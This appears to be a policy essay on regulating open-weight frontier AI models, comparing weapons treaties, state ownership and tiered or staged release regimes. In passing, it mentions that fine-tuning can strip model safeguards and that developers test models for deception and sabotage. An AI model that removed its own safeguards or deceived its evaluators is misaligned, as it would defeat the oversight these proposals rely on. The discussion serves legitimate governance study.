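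Schedules for models would apply earlier. Regulators might put models specially trained to design pathogens in the strictest class and let only approved institutions hold them. A general model that exceeded a danger threshold would go in the next class. Its developer would declare the training run, the test results and everyone who received the weights, and inspectors would repeat some of the tests. Ordinary models would need simple registration or nothing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose something close to this, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some high-stakes fields, weights released only to verified users. They also cite the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which assesses how new technologies affect the chemical weapons ban, as an example for AI.

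Laboratories can agree that a sample is sarin because a chemical has a fixed composition, but a model's behavior depends on the software around it and on any further training, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. Regulators would therefore have to classify a model by what a capable user could turn it into, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules cover precursors as well as finished weapons. They would also have to decide how much retraining to assume, because an attacker with a million dollars can do more than one with a home computer, and the same model could fall into different classes depending on which attacker they assume.

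Chlorine is a harder case because attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years, but so many industries use it that it is on none of the schedules. A strong programming model is similar because it is useful to both software companies and hackers. Regulators would restrict much of ordinary AI use if they put every such model in a strict class, but if they left them all out, the schedules would not cover the danger for which the evidence is strongest.

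### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans member states from developing or holding biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, and from passing them to anyone. The convention has no inspectorate, partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might also learn a company's secrets. Negotiators also disagreed about export controls and defensive research, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

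Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are trying again through a working group they set up in 2022, whose mandate includes possible legally binding measures (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). Procedural deadlock kept the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In August 2026 it was still negotiating a draft, with a December deadline (CBW Events, *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

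National law provides most of the everyday control. A US laboratory that wants to hold a listed dangerous pathogen or toxin must register with the government, secure its samples, record transfers and accept inspections. Anyone with access must pass a background check. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates export controls on biological and chemical materials. Some companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and the sequences they request.

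This system would be fairly easy to adapt for weights that a developer keeps private. Companies and research institutes would need a licence to hold a model above the danger threshold, and would have to vet their staff and record each transfer. Inspectors would check security at the licensed sites. Virologists could use an unrestricted version through the provider's servers after proving who they were and why they needed it, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. An American licensing law would also have to address free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include constitutional protections regardless.

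However, biological controls apply mainly to samples and equipment and leave much of the information unrestricted. Scientists have published the complete genetic sequence of the smallpox virus, but the only declared stocks are in two guarded laboratories. Someone with the sequence would still need synthetic DNA, a laboratory and considerable skill. An open-weight model might supply some of the skill, but governments could still control the DNA and some of the equipment. Cyberattacks have no similar bottleneck, because an attacker with a capable model needs only computers and a target. Weapons-style controls on materials therefore offer some protection against biological misuse even if weights are public, but almost none against hacking.

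### Copying, civil use and chips

All three treaties forbid members to hand over the weapons they cover, and the nearest counterpart for AI would be a ban on publishing certain weights. States with nuclear weapons almost never want to give them away, so the nuclear ban mostly requires what they would do anyway. But a company such as Moonshot publishes its weights for commercial reasons. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general technology that anyone can use and improve. A publication ban would therefore meet resistance from ordinary businesses and their customers on a scale nuclear regulators have rarely faced.

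Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, calling it a conceptual mistake to base AI policy on the nuclear comparison, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to treating all AI like plutonium, but a weaker one to a rule covering only a few models with a dangerous ability confirmed by testing. Many chemicals are also general-purpose, and governments have regulated the most dangerous of them without closing the chemical industry.

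How well weapons-style regulation fits also depends on whether a model's weights have been published. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests drawing on the rules for genetic engineering. Training a frontier model fits the nuclear description because it requires a large data centre full of scarce chips. Once the weights are published, the model is much closer to the genetic engineering case, because anyone can have the weights and many organisations can afford to run them.

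Chips make nuclear-style rules workable at the training stage because few companies can produce the most advanced ones and nobody can copy them like a file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding controls with technical inspections. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a seller would apply for a licence that identifies each chip, its buyer and any intended transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. A chip could also estimate from signal delays which country it was in, and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad.

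Such a system could delay an unlicensed developer or expose a secret training run, but chips are harder to supervise than uranium. The same cluster may train a commercial product, analyse intelligence and run military software, so an inspector who checks one use may learn about the others. Better training methods also let developers get stronger models from the same chips, whereas the explosive potential of a kilogram of plutonium doesn't grow from year to year. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by doing more computation while it answers, without a new training run that inspectors could notice.

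Timing matters more for weights than for most weapons. Inspectors who discover a hidden enrichment plant may still have months or years before it produces a bomb. Daley argues that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model gives them information but no warning. Export officials face the same limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after a model is published only if they target the right chokepoints, which are services or supplies that few firms provide.

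The most plausible weapons-style system would combine elements of the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes. Nuclear-style accounting could cover chips and large training runs, and a chemical-style classification could apply to finished models before release. Anyone holding weights that remain private could be required to have a licence like those for dangerous pathogens. These controls would all take effect before publication, so they would not reach models already in circulation.

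### What past failures suggest

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The ban had no inspectors, so other states had no agreed way to test their suspicions.

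A government could cheat in the same way on a ban against developing dangerous models, by putting the work in an ordinary-looking technology company. Violations of a ban against publishing them would be harder to hide, because the public can see a published model. But the violation would become visible only after the weights were out, so the ban would depend on deterring developers beforehand, and an anonymous leaker might not fear punishment.

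The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got round nuclear controls by taking information. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that supplied a European uranium enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using factories and middlemen in several countries. In 2003 American and European authorities intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December.

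Libya received centrifuge parts and plans for a nuclear weapon, but it never built a working enrichment plant. The years of engineering that remained gave other states time to act. Someone who steals the weights of a finished frontier model has much less work left to do. The thief still needs suitable chips to run the model, but can rent them or buy them from a smuggler. The comparison therefore supports strict security at laboratories and their suppliers, and suggests that governments should expect less time to respond after a theft than they had with Libya.

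Insiders can also defeat licensing. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. A model restricted to vetted staff would face a similar danger, and nothing would be missing to reveal the theft because the thief would take only a copy.

Supporters of restriction most directly cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They describe the cult as having limited expertise and argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI. The attack came two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so it shows the danger of weak controls on precursors more than a failure of the convention. Aum was also unusually well equipped, with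 ample money, its own production building and a chemist with a graduate degree, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax still failed.

If a lack of skill explains those failures, a capable model without safeguards could remove part of what has protected the public. If the cult mainly lacked suitable strains and reliable equipment, controls on materials would matter more than controls on model weights. The evidence so far does not show which explanation is correct.

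Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the record of biological terrorism, in which the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. Alexander expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, and expects governments to ban open weights soon after the first serious incident. On this view, campaigners gain little by demanding a ban early. This argument is more persuasive for hacking, where damage tends to build up over many attacks, than for a contagious virus, which could cause a catastrophe in a single release. Alexander acknowledges that a small attack may not come first, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly.

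## What would it mean for the state to own frontier models?

Weapons-style rules would leave frontier models with the companies that build them, subject to licensing and inspection. Under state ownership, the government would own the weights, or the company that makes them, and decide who may use them. Politicians and commentators use "nationalisation" for everything from a federal laboratory that replaces OpenAI to a minority shareholding in the company. Some of these arrangements would end public access to a model, while others would leave it unchanged.

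### Four arrangements

In a full nationalisation, the government takes over a company along with its weights, computers, contracts and staff. It could go on selling access to anyone, reserve the strongest models for ministries and the armed forces, or publish the weights. Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop Amazon or Moonshot from publishing their own weights, so a government that wanted to keep all frontier weights from the public would also need to ban publication.

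Under government custody, a narrower arrangement, the state would take the weights but leave the company and its staff in private hands. Engineers would work under contract on government-controlled servers. The company might sell a service that officials had approved, and officials would decide which customers could use which model. The company could not lawfully publish the weights, because it would no longer own them. This arrangement fits the aim of restriction most closely, since it transfers the one thing an attacker would want to copy. A disloyal employee would still be a danger, because staff would still have to work with the weights.

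A government could also build its own frontier models and forbid private firms to train comparable ones, as in a new Manhattan Project. Without that ban, the state would be just one more developer. Military and intelligence agencies would probably be the first users, and companies might receive weaker versions later. A public project can also be open. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus, whose weights anyone can download.

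A government that buys shares in an AI company owns part of it and receives part of the profits and votes. This does not in itself change who can use the company's models, because the company keeps the weights, chooses its customers and may publish a model unless enough directors object.

### The Sanders proposal

The best-known American proposal would make the state a shareholder in AI companies. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax of half the equity in any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as models.

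Companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, which would give it half the votes even at a company whose founders hold shares with extra voting power.

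A seven-member commission would manage the holdings. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would vote the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as its stake allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this cost the other shareholders money. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

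Sanders's summary of the bill lists no limit on who may use a model or rule about publishing weights. The votes could still matter, because the commission could tell its directors to oppose a dangerous release, and Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. But half the votes can block a shareholder resolution, not pass one, and boards usually leave product releases to managers. A different commission might favour publishing weights because it promotes fair competition. The fund would also earn its money largely from companies that sell access to closed models, which would give the government a financial reason to dislike free rivals.

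The blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that the plan cannot keep providing both income and control. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay small dividends, far below 5% of their value. To raise the promised cash, the government would have to sell shares, losing the votes attached to them, or make the companies pay out money they would have spent on research. The bill bars payouts that require a sale, so higher dividends are the obvious source. Higher dividends might please people who want slower AI development, but they would also hold back the growth that is supposed to enrich the public.

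The bill could also weaken competition, because the same commission would choose directors at rival companies and give them all the same goals. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service has warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges.

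Smaller stakes have support in both parties. President Trump said in June that he wanted to discuss them with AI companies. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI then reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Cameron cites a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the idea. Trump was still undecided in October. A 5% stake would bring the government money but would not by itself let it block a release.

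### The argument from the state's monopoly of force

People who want state ownership for the sake of safety argue that a government can enforce its laws only if nobody on its territory can defeat it. Suppose a company trained a model that could shut down the power grid and military networks, or design weapons that the army could not defend against. Officials could no longer make that company obey, so they would have to take control before the model was ready to use. Supporters say governments already treat nuclear weapons this way. Private contractors make many of the parts, but no company owns a finished bomb.

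Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in "The Project", a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thought that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and predicted a US government project by 2027 or 2028. "The Project" argues that companies could not protect their weights from Chinese intelligence, and that a technology with so much military power needed a proper chain of command. Aschenbrenner expected the result to look more like defence contracting than a seizure, with laboratories and cloud companies working for the government, an arrangement close to government custody with private staff.

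The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, focuses more on the character of the present owners. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Because outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, but Ackerman distrusts the companies in either case.

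Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats those figures as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is unfair, because the ordinary laws on injury and negligence would still apply below the threshold for blocking a release. Ackerman has a better point in objecting that a company is proposing the limits on its own product.

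Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a broader case in May 2026. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), a column in The Straits Times, summarises their case and then disagrees with it. Baig and Annett fear that misused AI could disrupt banks and power grids or help someone design a lethal pathogen. They also think a few companies will turn economic power into political power, and that the public deserves a return because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data.

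These reasons support different policies. If the public deserves a return, a tax or a shareholding could provide it without restricting access to the models. The fear that someone will use a model to make a lethal pathogen is a reason to control the weights, and owning half the profits would do little to prevent that. Public ownership might weaken the political influence of a few rich shareholders, but it would move much of their power to officials, who could also abuse it.

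The argument from force also depends on an ability that no model has publicly demonstrated. The two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network faced no defenders, and a government with armed forces, backup systems and its own AI is a much harder target. Supporters can answer that if officials wait for proof, it may come from a company they can no longer control. This is a reasonable argument for preparing a state takeover, though a weaker one for carrying it out now.

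Even if the danger is real, the state needs only the power to overrule the company, which it could get without buying the whole business. It would be enough to take custody of a few sets of weights and perhaps station officials on site who could shut down the servers. A licence would cost even less, but it works only as long as the company obeys.

Custody in one country would also delay the spread of similar models for only a limited time. If the US government had taken the weights of Claude Mythos 5 in June, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable hacking tool, in November. As training costs fell, the state would also have to watch many more companies. If a dollar bought three times as much effective computing power each year, through better chips and training methods, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $12 million four years later.

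### A bill that mentions nationalisation

A US Senate bill has already included nationalisation as an option. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Among other tasks, the programme would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

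The bill would not itself nationalise anything. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in the tests and, on request, give the department their code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill expressly covers open-source releases. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so a company could publish its weights after an alarming result unless Congress had passed a stricter law by then. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which might include licences.

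Giving the department a copy of the weights also differs from custody, because the company would keep and use its own copy. The second copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

### The economic case against ownership

The most general objection comes from Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft". He argues that in a competitive market, companies try many products and customers decide which ones survive. Under state ownership, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and political influence would matter more than product quality. He would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

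This is a strong argument about AI as an industry, but it has less force against state custody of a few dangerous models, which would leave thousands of companies free to compete in everything else. Thierer's category of soft nationalisation also groups together policies with very different effects. If a government owned 5% of OpenAI, it might favour the company over its rivals, but customers could still use ChatGPT, whereas a government with custody of the weights could cut them off.

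Khanna comes closer to this distinction by dividing the industry into layers. The case for ownership is strongest for the most capable general models. Chips, electricity and data centres are mainly a supply problem, which export controls and testing standards suit better than ownership does. Companies that build applications on other people's models need competition most and pose the least risk of catastrophe. Singapore, which specialises in applications and depends on foreign investors, would therefore lose a great deal from nationalisation and gain little safety.

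For the top layer, Khanna expects state-owned laboratories to be safer but also slower and less capable, because government departments reward caution more than experiment. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, producing a bomb in about three years, but it had one customer and a goal everyone could recognise, whereas a commercial AI laboratory has to find out what millions of users want. State ownership would therefore probably do less harm to a military programme than to a consumer product.

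Thierer and Khanna see the slowdown as a drawback, but Sanders wants the power to slow AI down, and someone who fears losing control of a powerful model may want the same. A country that slowed down would still have to consider how quickly its rivals were advancing.

A state that owned frontier models would also have to regulate itself. If a safety agency wanted to delay a model whose sales paid for public dividends, the finance ministry might object. Khanna prefers the state to act as the industry's regulator, which is easier when it does not also own one of the developers.

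### How the American nuclear monopoly began

American nuclear law is the closest precedent for state ownership of a dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs with public money under army control. *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes how Congress transferred the programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946 and made the central parts of nuclear technology a government monopoly.

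Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any produced later. Private owners were entitled to compensation. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, while smaller research facilities could stay private. Companies could run the government's plants under contract if they reported on their work and accepted frequent inspections.

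The monopoly still allowed outside use. The commission could distribute material to researchers, doctors and licensed businesses, as long as nobody received enough for a bomb. Congress directed it to supply enough for widespread independent research. The commission had to take the material back from anyone who broke safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. Uranium ore could stay privately owned, but nobody could transfer more than a trivial amount without a licence.

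A similar law for AI would give the state the weights of all models above a danger threshold and the data centres able to produce them. Companies would run those data centres under contract, and developers of weaker models could continue as before. Chips could remain privately owned under licence, like uranium ore. Scientists would use the strongest models through approved servers. Publishing those models' weights would be illegal, because nobody outside the government would have the right to transfer them.

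### Why Congress loosened it

The monopoly lasted eight years in its original form. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs, so American secrecy protected less. Engineers also expected reactors to produce electricity commercially. In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress for closer cooperation with allies and a larger role for private companies.

Congress agreed to let companies obtain nuclear material and build power plants but refused to let them own the fissile material, according to a budget official's letter described by the Eisenhower Foundation. Companies had to lease their fuel from the government. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) presented the change as a way to carry out an aim of the 1946 law, which had promised to strengthen free competition even as it created a monopoly.

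Congress ended the ownership rule in 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, attributed the change to the country's progress since 1954, especially in generating electricity. The law set out a long transition in which the commission could enrich uranium for private customers under long-term contracts from 1969, and power companies would have to own their fuel from mid-1973.

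The government kept control of nuclear material when it gave up ownership. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) did not change its powers to regulate nuclear material and plants and to attach safeguards to exports. Since then, the government has controlled privately owned fuel through licences, accounting and inspections. This weakens the claim that the state must own a technology to keep it safe, although the government did keep the weapons themselves.

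### What differs for software

A frontier model is harder to divide into civilian and military versions than nuclear fuel is. Fuel for an ordinary power station contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and its owner would need an enrichment plant to make it usable in one. The same model weights can help a customer write software or help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, and safeguards that can be removed do not separate these uses.

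The commission could lend a laboratory a few grams of plutonium, which was too little to make a bomb. Nobody can lend a harmless fraction of a model's weights, because a borrower needs the whole file to use the model and would then have the complete model. The commission could also recall its material, but recalling weights would not ensure their return, since a borrower could send back the file and keep a copy.

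Hosted access is much closer to the old loan system because the provider can supervise customers and cut them off. Private companies already do this, so the government could require it by law without owning the models. Ownership would add something only if officials thought the companies could not protect the weights or would refuse an order.

In 1946 the government had paid for the nuclear plants and already controlled nearly all the nuclear material, whereas private investors have paid for today's frontier models. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026, and a government that bought the leading companies at market prices would spend more than most countries produce in a year. Taking custody of only particular weights might cost less, but the owners would still have a claim to compensation.

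The 1946 monopoly also began when no other country had a bomb. If the United States passed a similar law now, Chinese companies would still have the weights of models only months behind the best American ones.

Cryptography shows how a state can lose control of software. The US government dominated research into codes until the 1970s, when academics published methods for communicating securely without first sharing a secret key. British government mathematicians had already discovered similar methods and kept them secret. Personal computers later made the new codes practical to use, and by 2000 the US government had relaxed most of its limits on exporting them. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, so a state might control training for longer than the US government controlled cryptography. It would lose that advantage once someone published a comparable model.

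### Would open weights lead to state provision?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that one probable result of a world dominated by open-weight models is "full AI communism", in which the state supplies AI as a public good. Ball made the argument in a July 2026 post about Kimi K3, which called that future "a dystopian hellscape" (the full post is reposted in onusoz, 2026).

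Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company has to earn the money back by selling access. If customers can use a free model that is nearly as good, investors have less reason to fund the next one. Ball therefore thinks that open weights slow AI down, and that eventually only the state would be willing to pay for training. As evidence, Ball recalls that people who favoured fast AI development lobbied the White House for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

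Ball did not ask for a ban and was willing to tolerate public weights at about K3's level of risk. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says Ball personally supports open models, but notes that many commentators have an incentive to criticize them, and OpenAI would benefit if fewer customers switched to free models.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the competition policy site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replies that a product isn't nationalised just because it is cheap. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Private suppliers can provide such goods, and open-source software is the standard example. The free operating system Linux copies many functions of Windows and macOS, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. They make their money from other things, such as services,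 applications and data.

Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If frontier models are much better than free ones, customers will keep paying for them and investment will continue. Customers who switch have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

Funding the next model is harder than that reply suggests. Customers may be happy with today's free model and still want a better one next year, but nobody will build it if they cannot recover the cost. Linux avoided this problem because many people and companies could each contribute a small piece, whereas a frontier training run needs a large sum and many chips at once. Some advocates of open models accept this and want governments to pay for the computing power, so Ball is right that the demand exists.

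But under the state provision that Ball fears, the government would pay for models that everyone could download, whereas government custody would keep models from the public. A government could also fund some open models while private companies kept selling others, much as public broadcasters exist beside commercial ones.

In the months after Ball's post, private companies kept publishing strong models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run a free model in its data centres, which fits Stout's argument. A laboratory without such a business has a harder time paying for its next model and is more likely to need a public subsidy.

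## What limits short of a ban or state ownership have been proposed?

Most of the detailed proposals would leave frontier models in private hands and let developers keep publishing many of them, subject to conditions. Some conditions depend on how a model performs in tests, and others on who will use it. The proposals also differ on who decides whether a model meets the conditions and what happens when it doesn't.

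### Mandatory testing

In July 2026, reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models led some people to accuse Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using dangerous models would not stop criminals from using them.

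Amodei supports three measures instead. Two concern China: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country, and stopping industrial-scale distillation of American models. The third would require every developer's sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* accuses Anthropic of trying to eliminate its open competitors indirectly, but endorses the testing.

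In his statement, Amodei does not say who would run the tests. Anthropic (2026) had described a procedure a month earlier in its Advanced AI Framework. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead recommends a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. OpenAI published its own blueprint in June, and Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

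| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI, as reproduced by Khan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any model above set scores on benchmarks, which the body would update regularly | The most capable models, with no threshold yet |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, the US government's testing centre |
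| Who decides on release | The developer, but an agency or court could penalise or restrict it | The developer at first, later the standards body | The developer |
| If the model fails | Fines, a bar on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already released | Nothing binding at first, later exclusion from the US market | The developer may release it but must publish the findings and its response |

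These differences matter more for open weights than for closed models. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the legal deadline for testing it. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. If a test completed after release found a serious danger, the developer could withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one.

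Anthropic's remedies have a similar gap. A fine or a bar on future releases might deter a developer, but an order limiting the use of a published model could not reach private copies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The written framework is more tentative and offers lawmakers several options, including one in which the agency could act only by going to court.

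Hassabis's plan would eventually require a frontier model to pass review before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This suits open weights better because the decision comes before publication. At first, though, laboratories would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A voluntary period of a year or more would take up most of that time.

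### Tiered and staged release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose several levels of access rather than a pass-or-fail test. Such a test leaves little room for a model that is too dangerous for everyone to download but valuable to some researchers. They want national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, to set danger thresholds and publish testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.

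Developers could publish the weights of any model below the thresholds. If a model exceeded them but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, and they would have to apply first, much as they now do for genetic data from UK Biobank. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. If neither arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

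Özcan and colleagues don't trust licence terms to prevent misuse, citing reports that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama for military purposes although its licence forbade this. The restricted downloads they propose carry some of the same risk, since a vetted researcher who receives the weights could copy them or have them stolen by a hacker. A sandbox is safer, but it rules out some research that requires direct access to the weights.

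Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, lets the developer decide how open to make a model. It released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026 and then published its reasoning. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A few selected users, including defenders, might first get access to a model through an API. Access could then widen to the public under monitoring.

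Thinking Machines also describes an intermediate stage, hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model with their own data on the provider's servers. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, while the provider can still watch for misuse and cut them off. The provider would publish the weights last, if at all. A model that is too risky to publish today might become safe once software companies have fixed more of their systems. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through a product called Tinker, so it would profit from this stage.

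Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it internally and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they offered no more dangerous help than existing open-weight models. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

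Wallace and colleagues warned about this comparison, in which each release looks harmless beside the one before. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough, and it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound or its ease of customisation made harmful abilities easier to use. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, so outsiders can't check whether it is following its own policy.

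### Access by purpose and identity

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose regulating who may use a model as well as how its developer releases it. The lowest tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download anonymously. The middle tier is for research, development and business, and users would have to register and prove their identity as the models became more capable. Some weights in this tier could be open. Frontier models would be in the top tier. Only vetted organisations could use them, through hosted or similarly controlled access, and the provider would record their use.

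An independent body would give each model four ratings from 1 to 3, for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of errors or misuse in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model's capability rating would override its stated purpose, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching tool. Autonomy can also raise the tier. It is rated on a five-level scale, from systems that only answer questions to those that can obtain resources, start other agents or change how they run.

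Toh and Jain would also narrow access to a model, or provisionally move it up a tier, if people could remove its safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user can make. A regulator who applied the rule literally might therefore leave few open-weight models in the middle tier. Toh and Jain accept that their system would concentrate frontier models in fewer hands and that some developers would publish anyway.

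### Small counterparts of closed models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. Researchers could examine the analog while the laboratory kept its strongest weights private. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and distil the larger model into it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, so a closed model the size of Kimi K3 would need one with 14 to 140 billion.

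The laboratory would first check that the analog did not help people extract the larger model's abilities or defeat its safeguards. National AI safety institutes could audit compliance. A laboratory that failed to publish could face a fine, a suspension of future releases or a public notice. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that computing and hosting for an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759. A K3-sized model would need a larger analog, which would cost more, though probably still little compared with training the original.

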